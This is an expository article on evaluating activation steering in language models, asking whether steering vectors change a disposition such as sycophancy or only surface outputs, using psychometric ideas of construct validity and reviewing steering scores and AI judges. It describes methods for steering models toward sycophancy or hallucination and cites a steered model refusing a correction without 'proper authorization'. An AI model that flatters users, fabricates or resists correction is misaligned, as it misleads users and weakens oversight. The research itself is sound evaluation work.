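# How to tell whether steering changed a language model's disposition or only its output

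## What would it mean for steering to change a disposition?

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs by altering some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns input text into output text. The trained model itself stays the same. Researchers use steering to make models more honest, more or less willing to refuse requests, or less sycophantic (less likely to agree with a user's beliefs whether or not they are correct).

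Nearly any steering changes a model's output, which makes the results hard to interpret. If a model agrees with its users less often after steering, it may have become less sycophantic, or it may just have a new habit of answering "no". Psychologists have worked on a similar problem since the 1950s, because they have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety, from behaviour alone. Their methods for working out what a test score measures apply fairly well to steered models.

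### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector: one from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, or MLP. If r is the vector that enters a layer and r′ the vector that leaves it, then, in the notation of Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*,

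r′ = r + Attn(r) + MLP(r + Attn(r)).

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for each possible next token. Because every layer adds to the stream, an experimenter can add to it too, and all the later layers will compute with the altered sum.

What to add? An early answer, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), was to run the model on two prompts with opposite content, such as love and hate, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, replaced the single pair with a dataset of pairs, so that the accidents of any one pair would average out. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one of which shows the behaviour of interest.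 The experimenter runs each question through the model twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the letter of the other answer, and records the activations at that letter in one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over N questions:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, sycophantic answer) − a(question, opposite answer)].

While the model writes its reply, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

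h′ = h + αv.

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. In one example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 7B replies that this is a great idea. At strength −2, it replies that desserts are too high in sugar, fat and calories to live on.

Panickssery and colleagues expected the pairing to cancel confounding variables. It does cancel whatever the two halves of a pair share, such as the topic of the question, but it can't cancel a difference that is consistent across all the pairs. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), which uses CAA, takes its vector from 100 questions in which the user states an incorrect belief. In each pair, the sycophantic answer endorses the belief and the truthful answer corrects it, so a direction for plain agreement would fit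 the pairs as well as a direction for sycophancy.

Increasing α does not reliably strengthen the trait. Chen and colleagues tried CAA at several strengths on three models and three datasets, and found an average rank correlation of −0.12 between strength and the intended effect. A value near 1 would mean that the effect consistently increased with strength. On one model, Gemma, honesty rose at moderate strength, collapsed at higher strength and then partly recovered.

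### Four explanations for a "no"

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher builds a sycophancy vector with CAA and subtracts it from a chat model's activations. She tests the model on 100 messages in which a user states something false and asks whether the model agrees. The model agrees 60 times before steering and 20 times after. The drop has at least four possible explanations.

She hopes steering has made the model less deferential, so that the user's opinion carries less weight in its answer. But it may instead have made the model more likely to say "no" whatever the user has said. Her test can't separate the two, since "no" is the right answer to all 100 messages. An anti-sycophancy vector can also lower agreement with true statements, as Buchan found in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026). *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes a similar pattern,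 "forced contrarianism", in which a negatively steered model avoids affirming even uncontroversial truths.

A third possibility is that steering makes the model's tone colder without changing its verdicts. A judge who mistakes warmth for flattery will then record less sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a model steered with a "skeptic" vector replied to an opinion with "I must respectfully disagree", but its forced-choice answer on the same item did not change.

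The fourth explanation is damaged fluency. Panickssery and colleagues noticed that large steering strengths degrade text, and a model that can't produce a coherent "yes" will agree less often for that reason alone. In the semantic-collapse study, one steered reply to an elementary mathematical truth was "No, I don't have the ability to disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement."

*Playing Devil's Advocate* also tested steered versions of a Qwen model on eight true and eight false claims. An AI grader found the correct fact in all 16 replies under CAA, and in all 16 under each of two persona vectors, Skeptic and Judge. The test is small, but it is some evidence that a vector can reduce sycophancy without making the model deny everything. The four explanations can also all be true at once, in which case the researcher needs to know how much of the drop each one accounts for.

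### Dispositions, constructs and indicators

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Glass is fragile because it would break if struck, dropped or squeezed, and one breakage is weak evidence of that. Similarly, a sycophantic model tends to agree when a user states a false belief, praise a poor essay when the user hopes for praise, and back down when a user objects to a correct answer. A steering vector that changed only how the model responds to false beliefs would have changed something narrower than sycophancy.

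Nobody observes a disposition directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume test performance reflects. A construct gets its meaning from statements of the form "people with this attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y, with some probability." Its indicators are the observable responses that serve as evidence for it. For sycophancy, an indicator might be one yes-or-no answer, one score from an AI judge, or a rate. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), for example, takes the questions a model first answers correctly and measures how often it switches to a wrong answer after the user objects.

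A trait with a single name may be more than one disposition. Chen and colleagues cite work finding that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise lie along different directions in a model's activations, and that experimenters can steer one without the other. If that holds generally, a single "sycophancy score" combines at least two quantities, and researchers would have to specify which one they intend to change.

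### A simple measurement model

Psychologists often connect a construct to its indicators with a linear equation. For item number j of a test,

x_j = τ_j + λ_j ξ + ε_j.

Here x_j is the score on the item, and ξ (xi) is the amount of the construct, which has no subscript because all the items share it. The loading λ_j (lambda) is the number of points by which the item's score rises when ξ rises by one unit. The intercept τ_j (tau) is the score to expect when ξ is zero. The error ε_j (epsilon) collects whatever moves the score by chance, such as the randomness with which a model picks its next token. (For yes-or-no items the same equation usually describes an underlying inclination, which becomes a "yes" above some threshold.)

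Steering can change a score through any of the first three terms on the right, and also through something the equation leaves out, a response habit that many items share. Call the habit η (eta), here an inclination to agree with whatever the user says, and let γ_j (gamma) be its effect on item j:

x_j = τ_j + λ_j ξ + γ_j η + ε_j.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose three items each measure how strongly a model agrees, from 0 to 10. In the first, a user states a false claim (τ = 3, λ = 2, γ = 2). In the second, a user wants to hear that a weak essay is good (τ = 4, λ = 1, γ = 1). In the third, a user states a true fact, so agreeing requires no deference (τ = 9, λ = 0, γ = 2). Before steering, ξ is 1 and η is 0.

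| What steering changes | False claim | Weak essay | True fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| The construct: ξ falls from 1 to 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| First item's intercept: τ falls from 3 to 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| First item's loading: λ falls from 2 to 0 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| The shared habit: η falls from 0 to −1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The false-claim item drops from 5 to 3 in every case, so it can't by itself distinguish a less sycophantic model from the alternatives. The essay item helps distinguish a change in the false-claim item's intercept or loading, because such a change would leave the essay score where it was. Only the true-fact item can reveal the habit. This is the idea behind discriminant validity, which is evidence that a measure of one construct isn't measuring a similar one.

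The intercept and loading rows are identical, but they describe different failures. A lower intercept means that the model is more likely to answer "no" to the item at every level of sycophancy, perhaps because steering made it reject one particular phrasing. A loading of zero means that sycophancy no longer affects the response to the item, as would happen if the model gave everyone the same garbled reply. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to vary ξ another way, perhaps with an instruction to flatter the user. If that raises ξ to 2, the model with the lower intercept scores 5 on the false-claim item and the model with the zero loading still scores 3. Measurement invariance means that neither change has occurred, so equal levels of the construct give the same distribution of responses with and without steering.

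More data of the same kind won't settle any of this. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height as an example. If someone measures a person many times with an unbiased ruler, the errors cancel and the average approaches the true height. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, men by more, and averaging the reported heights doesn't remove the exaggeration. A model's habit of saying "no" is a similar error, and testing it on 10,000 false claims would measure the habit more precisely without removing it.

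Habits of this kind showed up long ago in tests of people. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", regardless of the item. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, found the equivalent in steering. Their small Llama model had to judge whether a second sentence followed from a first or contradicted it, and it never answered "contradiction". A steering vector raised accuracy on the contradiction items to 100%, but mostly by pushing the model toward the word "contradiction" rather than by repairing its reasoning. When they applied the same vector to items where the second sentence did follow, and which the model already got right, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. They had expected this because success on the contradiction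 items almost always coincided with that one label in the data used to build the vector, a weakness shared by a sycophancy vector built only from false claims.

### What makes a test valid

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. Cronbach and Meehl introduced the idea for tests that have no unquestionable standard to check them against. They imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but the claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test could instead measure academic ambition, for instance. In their example, the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety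 scale (0.68). Such agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct is called convergent validity. The scores hardly correlate with social class or vocational aims, which is evidence against the ambition explanation. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to report a degree of validity and never to conclude that a test "is valid".

They also discuss a case similar to steering, in which coaching raises pupils' scores on a mental test. The test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves the pupils' intellectual work in school, but a poor one if it improves only their test-taking. In the case of steering, the steering vector is the coaching, the sycophancy benchmark is the test, and the model's behavior in conversations that look nothing like the benchmark is the schoolwork.

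Later theorists disagreed about what validity is. The psychologist Samuel Messick held that it belongs to an interpretation of test scores, never to the test itself. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, explains this view and concludes from it that changing the respondent changes what a score could mean. When a language model takes a test that worked well on people, the interpretation of its scores therefore has to be justified again. By the same reasoning, evidence from an unsteered model doesn't automatically apply to the steered one.

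*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Validity is then a fact about the test and the world, so a test could be valid before anyone had collected evidence, or invalid despite strong correlations. For Messick, validity is a judgement about how much support an interpretation has, so it can grow or shrink with the evidence while the test stays the same. Shepard (2016), replying to Borsboom and colleagues, doubted that simplicity was much of a virtue here but agreed with their main demand, a theory of how the person taking the test arrives at the answers.

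For steering, the causal account has the advantage of specifying that the vector must change the disposition, which must in turn change the answers. But a test can meet the causal definition and still mislead, because the definition requires the construct to affect the score but doesn't rule out other influences. In the symbols above, it requires only a nonzero loading, whereas a steering study also needs the intercepts, loadings and shared habits to stay the same between the two conditions. To show that they did, a researcher who accepts the causal definition still has to accumulate evidence patiently, much as Messick recommended.

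### How the vocabulary reached AI evaluation

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into computing through work on fairness. They argued that computer scientists tend to confuse a construct with its operationalization, the measurable stand-in for it. One of their examples is a risk score used in American courts, which counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrest and reoffending are different events. Others have since applied the framework to language models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses it to examine AI judges, which are language models that score the outputs of other models.

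For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often including definitions of alignment targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A researcher who evaluates steering with a published benchmark may therefore be relying on a score whose meaning nobody has checked.

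Formal models alone don't remove the problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined factor models, which explain many benchmark scores by a few underlying capabilities, and found that the dominant "capability" was apparently a proxy for model size. For experiments that try to change a model's tendencies, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) calls for evidence both that the instrument measures the tendency and that the manipulation, rather than a confound, produced the difference. Steering experiments need both kinds of evidence because the same reply is used as an indicator of the tendency and as the outcome of the experiment.

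### Does a language model have dispositions at all?

One objection is that a language model predicts tokens, and that words like "honesty" and "sycophancy" apply only to people. Lin's 2027 review describes two experiments that lend this some support. In one, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's apparent moral preferences. In the other, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

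A purely behavioural reading answers most of the objection. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses and makes no claim about a psychological state behind them. Cronbach and Meehl allowed for something similar in people. A construct may start as a summary of behaviours that occur together, but it goes beyond the data because it predicts behaviour in untested situations. On this reading, a model is sycophantic if it defers to users across many kinds of conversation. Steering has changed that disposition if the model defers less across them, including in kinds that weren't used to build the steering vector.

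The behavioural reading also makes the objection testable. If a model still agrees when a researcher rewords the prompt or changes the topic, it has a tendency to agree in the only sense that most claims about steering require. If its agreement flips with the punctuation, there is no stable tendency for steering to change.

Defining a disposition as a summary of a model's answers doesn't satisfy Borsboom and colleagues, who want an attribute that causes the answers, which a summary can't do. Anyone who holds their view needs evidence about the model's internal states as well as its behaviour. So does anyone who wants to say that a steered model has stopped representing the user's opinion as a reason to agree. Two models could give the same answers in every conversation so far for different internal reasons, and then answer differently in the next one.

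## What do the usual steering scores record?

To show that a steering vector reduced sycophancy, a researcher has to turn the model's behaviour into a number. Some scores are based on the text the steered model writes, and others on the probabilities it assigns to prewritten answers. Researchers then usually average the score over many prompts, which loses further detail, such as how the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

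### Counting words

The crudest score is a word count. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* counted words such as "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon" in a model's replies to test a vector meant to make it talk about weddings. This works reasonably well for a topic, because talking about weddings mostly means using such words. But a reply that repeats "wedding" 30 times scores higher than a sensible description of a wedding.

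Sycophancy has no such vocabulary, since "great idea" appears in both flattery and honest praise. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that a poor word list for one behaviour also makes comparisons with other behaviours unfair. They had similar doubts about a second test from the wedding study, which used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The vector passed if texts with increasing amounts of wedding content had lower perplexity under the steered model than under the original. This test is hard to extend to truthfulness because it is hard to write a series of statements that become gradually more factual.

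### Multiple-choice scores

Panickssery and colleagues measured steering with questions that had two lettered options, one of which matched the target behaviour. Let z₊ and z₋ be the logits of the two letters, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before it converts them into probabilities. The probability of the matching answer, considering only these two letters, is

p = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)).

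Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the logit difference instead:

m = z₊ − z₋.

Since p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), steering always moves the two scores in the same direction on a given question, but the sizes of the changes can differ a lot. If m starts at −1, an increase of 2 takes p from 27% to 73%, and the other answer becomes more likely. If m starts at 4, the same increase takes p only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The average logit difference can therefore improve even if the model's most likely letter stays the same on every question.

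Both scores also ignore every token except the two letters. Suppose steering reduces the letters' combined probability from 99% to 1%, so that the model almost always writes something else. If the ratio between the two letters' probabilities stays the same, so do both scores. Something like this may happen at high strengths. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts were hard to steer at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logit difference, but the replies were often incoherent or off topic.

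Another problem is that people rarely talk to a model in multiple choice. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change it. They gave it a standing instruction never to let users change it, then asked whether it would authorize a change to a more formal tone. Given options A and B, the steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change." When asked without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization". The paper prints only one reply in each format to this one question, so the example shows only that the two formats can produce different answers.

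*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) offers fairly reassuring evidence that multiple-choice results carry over to free text. It turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and had GPT-4 rate the replies from 1 to 10. The mean-difference vector, the kind CAA uses, performed best on most datasets in both formats. However, the ranking of methods could stay the same even if every method had a much weaker effect in free text.

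Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The effects on the questions used to choose the settings predicted the effects on new multiple-choice questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Raj also tested sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in free text, where the effects carried over unevenly. A multiple-choice score is therefore good evidence about further questions of the same kind, but weaker evidence about conversation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) suggests this is because steering has to change only one token in multiple choice but has to persist across a whole reply in real use.

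### The likelihood of prepared answers

Pres and colleagues thought that the mixed results on steering came partly from poor evaluations. They listed four requirements for a better one:

- It tests the model in open-ended text.
- It takes account of how confident the model is in the tokens it produces.
- It allows comparisons between behaviours.
- It compares the steered model with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

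They illustrated the second with a vector for myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The model had to choose between a new car today and a better one in a year, and its answer began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". It continued with "latter option", the farsighted choice, but "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have produced the opposite answer. None of the unsteered model's ten most likely next words was myopic, so steering had a large effect that the single reply didn't show.

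Their own score doesn't use sampling. For truthfulness, myopia and corrigibility, they took 50 open-ended prompts per dataset and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one that matched the behaviour and one that opposed it. They then computed how likely Llama 2 7B Chat was to write each continuation, with and without steering. The table gives the average changes in rescaled log-likelihood for the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model favoured the behaviour least. ITI (inference-time intervention) shifts the outputs of selected attention heads in a "truthful" direction.

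| Intervention | Matching continuations | Opposing continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, toward truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| CAA, away from hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| CAA, toward corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| CAA, toward myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The truthfulness result is what success should look like, since true continuations became more likely and hallucinated ones less. With the myopia vector, both the myopic continuations and the opposing ones became less likely. The probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, so some other text must have become more likely, and the score doesn't show what it was. It might be a more natural way of expressing a myopic choice, a change of subject, or gibberish, and a random vector of the same strength might have had a similar effect. Because the opposing continuations fell by 0.03 more, a score that used only the difference between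 the two would record only a shift toward myopia.

For some purposes, it is enough to make bad continuations less likely. Pres and colleagues give toxicity as an example, and they counted the vector against hallucination as a success even though it worked mainly by suppressing hallucinated text. But this is enough only if good continuations stay as likely as before. If they fall too, the model may have become less likely to write any sensible answer to the question.

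Pres and colleagues tested the sycophancy vector on truthful and hallucinated sentences, because Panickssery and colleagues had suspected that making a model more sycophantic might make it less truthful. All the shifts were 0.01 or smaller. This is mild evidence that the vector doesn't affect truthfulness, but it isn't evidence about whether the vector changes sycophancy.

The method also has weaknesses. GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama might never write anything like them, so a change in their likelihood might have little effect on its replies. Pres and colleagues also rescaled the steered and unsteered likelihoods separately, so the numbers in the table aren't plain changes in log probability. The study is now mainly of historical interest, as an early check of CAA on a single model from 2023, but steering papers still use scores with the faults it described.

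### A trait score and a coherence score

An AI judge can grade ordinary replies for any behaviour that someone can describe. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an evaluation of this kind that several later studies reuse. According to *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026), the model answers 20 questions per trait, ten times each. One judge scores how strongly each reply expresses the trait, and another scores how coherent it is. Repeating each question makes the results depend less on any one unusual reply.

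The second score, coherence, is needed because strong steering ruins text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20. The trait score rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence fell steeply throughout and approached zero. Researchers therefore compare trait scores at a fixed level of coherence. *Persona Vectors* used a floor of 75 out of 100, and Heyman and Vandeputte estimated the trait score at a coherence of exactly 80.

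Coherence here means only that a reply is intelligible. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used CAA to steer Qwen3-8B to a hallucination score of 98.7 out of 100 while its average coherence stayed at 75 or above. The model made things up in nearly every reply, but its prose remained readable. A minimum coherence score would also fail to screen out an anti-sycophancy vector that made a model deny true statements in good English.

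The trait score can also combine behaviours, such as praise and agreement, that may reflect different dispositions. Jin and colleagues built a steering method that aims for a requested average score, and they print replies to a user who suggests that modern architecture lacks charm. At a requested sycophancy of 40, the model praises the "insightful and thoughtful question". At 60 it moves from praise to agreement, and at 80 it "couldn't agree with you more". Jin and colleagues chose these replies for readability, so they are only an illustration.

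An average of 60 might mean that every reply scores 60, or that 60% of replies score 100 and the rest score 0. Jin and colleagues warn that individual answers can deviate from the requested score. Average coherence is ambiguous in the same way. On new questions, their method kept an average coherence of 75.5 across three traits on a Llama model, but only one trait was above the floor. All of this assumes that the judge scores correctly.

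*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports two measurements alongside the judge's. The first is the model's choices in strategic games, which don't require a judge to interpret tone. The second is the projection of the model's activations onto the persona vector, which measures how far they point in its direction. The projection is much weaker evidence in a steered model, because adding a positive multiple of the vector to the activations automatically increases their projection onto it at that layer, whatever the model writes.

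### One number for everything: AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, combined the trait and the quality of the reply in a single number. They tested steering toward 500 concepts, one of their examples being the Golden Gate Bridge, on ordinary instructions. A judge gives each reply a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

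S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. An ordinary mean would give 1.33 to a reply that expresses the concept fluently and has nothing to do with the instruction. The harmonic mean gives it 0, which is more sensible for a benchmark meant to find useful methods.

The price is that very different replies can tie. Imagine a vector for flattery and a user who asks how to store tomatoes. One reply gushes about the user's wonderful taste and barely gets to the tomatoes, so it scores (2, 1, 2). Another pays one compliment and then explains the storage properly, for (1, 2, 2). Both come to

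3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.5.

Someone who wants to know what steering did to the model would want to distinguish these two replies. The first shows the trait fully but strays from the question, while the second shows it partially and still answers the question. Neither score depends on whether the storage advice is right, since the instruction score measures only how well a reply relates to the request.

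Some steering methods have raised the composite score while lowering relevance. Heyman and Vandeputte's best method scored 0.871 on the smaller of two Gemma models, compared with 0.731 for prompting the model to include the concept. They found that the gain came from stronger expression of the concept, while relevance dropped noticeably. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, report the three subscores next to each composite, so readers can see when one rises and another falls. On the same small Gemma, their method raised the composite from 1.05 with prompting to 1.51. The concept score nearly doubled, from 0.74 to 1.42, while relevance fell from 1.77 to 1.47.

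The order of averaging also matters. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each reply, but the composites of Jafari and colleagues match the harmonic mean of the average subscores, which can give a higher score. If one reply scores (2, 0, 2) and another (0, 2, 2), the first method gives each reply 0. The second averages the subscores to (1, 1, 2) and gives a composite of 1.2, even though neither reply both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

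When the composite is calculated for each reply, it can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Wu and colleagues report an average of 0.239 for difference-in-means vectors and 0.894 for prompting. Since the lowest score above 0 is 1, an average of 0.239 means that at least three quarters of the replies got a 0 on at least one of the component ratings. The composite alone doesn't show whether those replies lacked the concept or were incoherent.

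Those two failures need opposite fixes, so Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, had a judge label each of 1.4 million steered replies as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful or over-steered (the reply no longer addresses the prompt coherently). Across all the strengths they tried, 11% to 23% of replies were successful, depending on the model and method. As strength rose, under-steering steadily gave way to over-steering, with a limited range of success in between. The location and width of this range varied greatly between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. An average score at any single strength therefore combines cases where steering was too weak with cases where it was too strong.

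### What an average hides

Until 2024, most studies reported only how steering affected a whole test set. Tan and colleagues looked at individual prompts. They made CAA vectors for 40 datasets, covering traits such as narcissism, openness and corrigibility, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each prompt, they measured the logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

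For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between prompts, and some were negative, meaning that steering toward the behaviour made the matching answer less likely. In several datasets, this happened for almost half the prompts. In some datasets, such as the one for myopia, the prompts tended to form two clusters.

An average doesn't show when a vector has opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 2 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 1 on 40. The mean change is +0.8, the same as for a vector that raises it by 0.8 on all 100. Running the same prompts again would give essentially the same reversals, because a model computes its logits before it samples any token, so they aren't caused by chance in sampling.

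Part of the variation came from the format of the test. Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter went with the matching answer, and whether "Yes" or "No" did, so that the vector wouldn't just encode a letter or a word. Steering still worked better with some letters or words than with others. For corrigibility, it had more effect when the matching answer was B, and for one dataset on self-awareness, when it was A. Adjusting for the model's usual preference for a letter doesn't remove this bias, because the letter affects how far steering moves the answer. Such biases accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

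Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found much the same with Llama 2 on 36 of these datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test prompts, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Methods other than CAA can be unreliable too. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried three of them on up to 36 models, and many models showed no improvement or got worse.

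### Why steering works on some prompts and not others

The best-supported explanation is that the differences CAA averages sometimes point in many directions, so the resulting vector may resemble hardly any of them. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on the datasets whose differences agreed most in direction. Steering was also more reliable when the two kinds of example were well separated along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separability track steerability across several model families, even after controlling for the main confounders.

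Braun (2025) concludes in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering fails when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had suggested another possibility, that what people call one behaviour may be several separate ones in the model. If so, the mixed results would point to a possible problem with how the behaviour is defined, as well as with the vector. A dataset named "sycophancy" could cover two or three dispositions, and the average vector might strengthen one while weakening another.

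Braun and colleagues built steering vectors from the same examples using seven prompt formats. The average effects were similar, but the vectors often differed greatly in direction, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). So nearly unrelated changes to a model's activations can produce about the same score, and the score doesn't show which of them, if any, changed the disposition.

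*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studies simpler cases in which the model completes a sentence with one word. Billa applied the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to activations from a middle or late layer and measured how often they already gave the right answer. This accuracy predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 families of concepts. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised the probability of a target continent by 0.77, but it typically changed the probability by less than 0.01 for concepts involving odd and even numbers.

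According to Billa, adding a steering vector mostly promotes the words that the vector itself projects onto in the output vocabulary. This isn't a problem when the goal is to make a model say "Europe", but it is more worrying for sycophancy, because a vector that directly promotes "no" would do very well on any score that consists of the probability of "no". Billa didn't test dispositions, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies to them.

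The failures follow a pattern, and something about the prompt, the concept and the steering strength determines much of the outcome early in the reply. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations during the first few tokens whether a reply would be under-steered, successful or over-steered. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was about 0.7 on concepts that weren't in its training data.

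### Averages and tendencies

If a disposition is a tendency across many situations, a researcher also needs to know how much the effect of steering varies between them. Some variation is expected. A person who resolves to be more honest will probably improve more with friends than at job interviews, and a model that already contradicts false claims about geography has little room to improve there. Reversals are harder to reconcile with a changed disposition. If a vector makes a model less deferential on 70% of prompts and more deferential on 30%, the claim that steering made the model less sycophantic is true on average but false for that 30%.

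Steering scores also depend on the situations tested. Tan and colleagues made vectors without instructions about the target behaviour, then tested them with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged it. Vectors that did well in the original setting tended to do well in the new ones, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average. Transfer also tended to be worse where the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This is a problem because people mostly want to steer models toward things they don't normally do.

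Ordinary tasks can shift the results further. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) applied vectors for writing traits to summaries and emails. Two traits, second-person narration and the use of headers, transferred poorly in both models tested, while a tweet-like style came out much more strongly than in the original setting. Stylistic traits like these should transfer more easily than honesty, although Fan and colleagues found surface features such as emojis harder to steer than more abstract ones.

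A researcher who finds reversals should check where they occur. If they depend on the order of the answer options, the test is probably at fault, and a different format may remove them. If they occur mainly in conversations where a user pushes back, steering has changed how the model responds to false claims but has also made it more likely to give in under pressure.

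## Can an AI judge tell a changed trait from a changed style?

Most scores for traits such as sycophancy come from an AI judge. A judge can score a response as less sycophantic just because its tone is colder, so the judge needs validating.

Tone and content can change separately. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model summaries of statistical results, with instructions that ranged from neutral to "brutally critical as possible", and collected 480 reports. When a confounding variable explained the results, the harsh instructions changed the tone of 25 reports out of 30 and the conclusion of none. When the effect was genuine, the same instructions led the model to wrongly doubt it in 29 reports out of 30. Balani and Panda changed the prompt, not the activations, but a steering vector could plausibly change only the tone or change the conclusion.

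An AI judge assigned these labels, and it didn't separate tone from content very cleanly. Its instructions reserved the label "tone-only" for reports that still reached the right conclusion. Yet for the genuine effect under harsh instructions, it marked 100% of the reports as changed only in tone and also marked 97% as wrong in substance.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the construct, and it should change when a small edit changes the construct. They measure each condition as a rate:

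S = probability that the verdict stays the same after a construct-preserving edit

R = probability that the verdict changes after a construct-changing edit

A judge that answers "not sycophantic" to everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that flips its verdict at every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither judge bases its verdict on what the reply says, yet averaging S and R would give both 0.5. Neither rate limits the other, so a judge could pass every stability test and still never detect a changed trait.

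An AI judge can be relatively insensitive to style and still fail to recognize differences in substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on research ideas rewritten in different styles, including OpenReviewer, a model specialized for reviewing scientific papers. When its prompt included background literature from the field, OpenReviewer's scores changed less with style than those of any other judge. It also never scored a better idea above a worse one.

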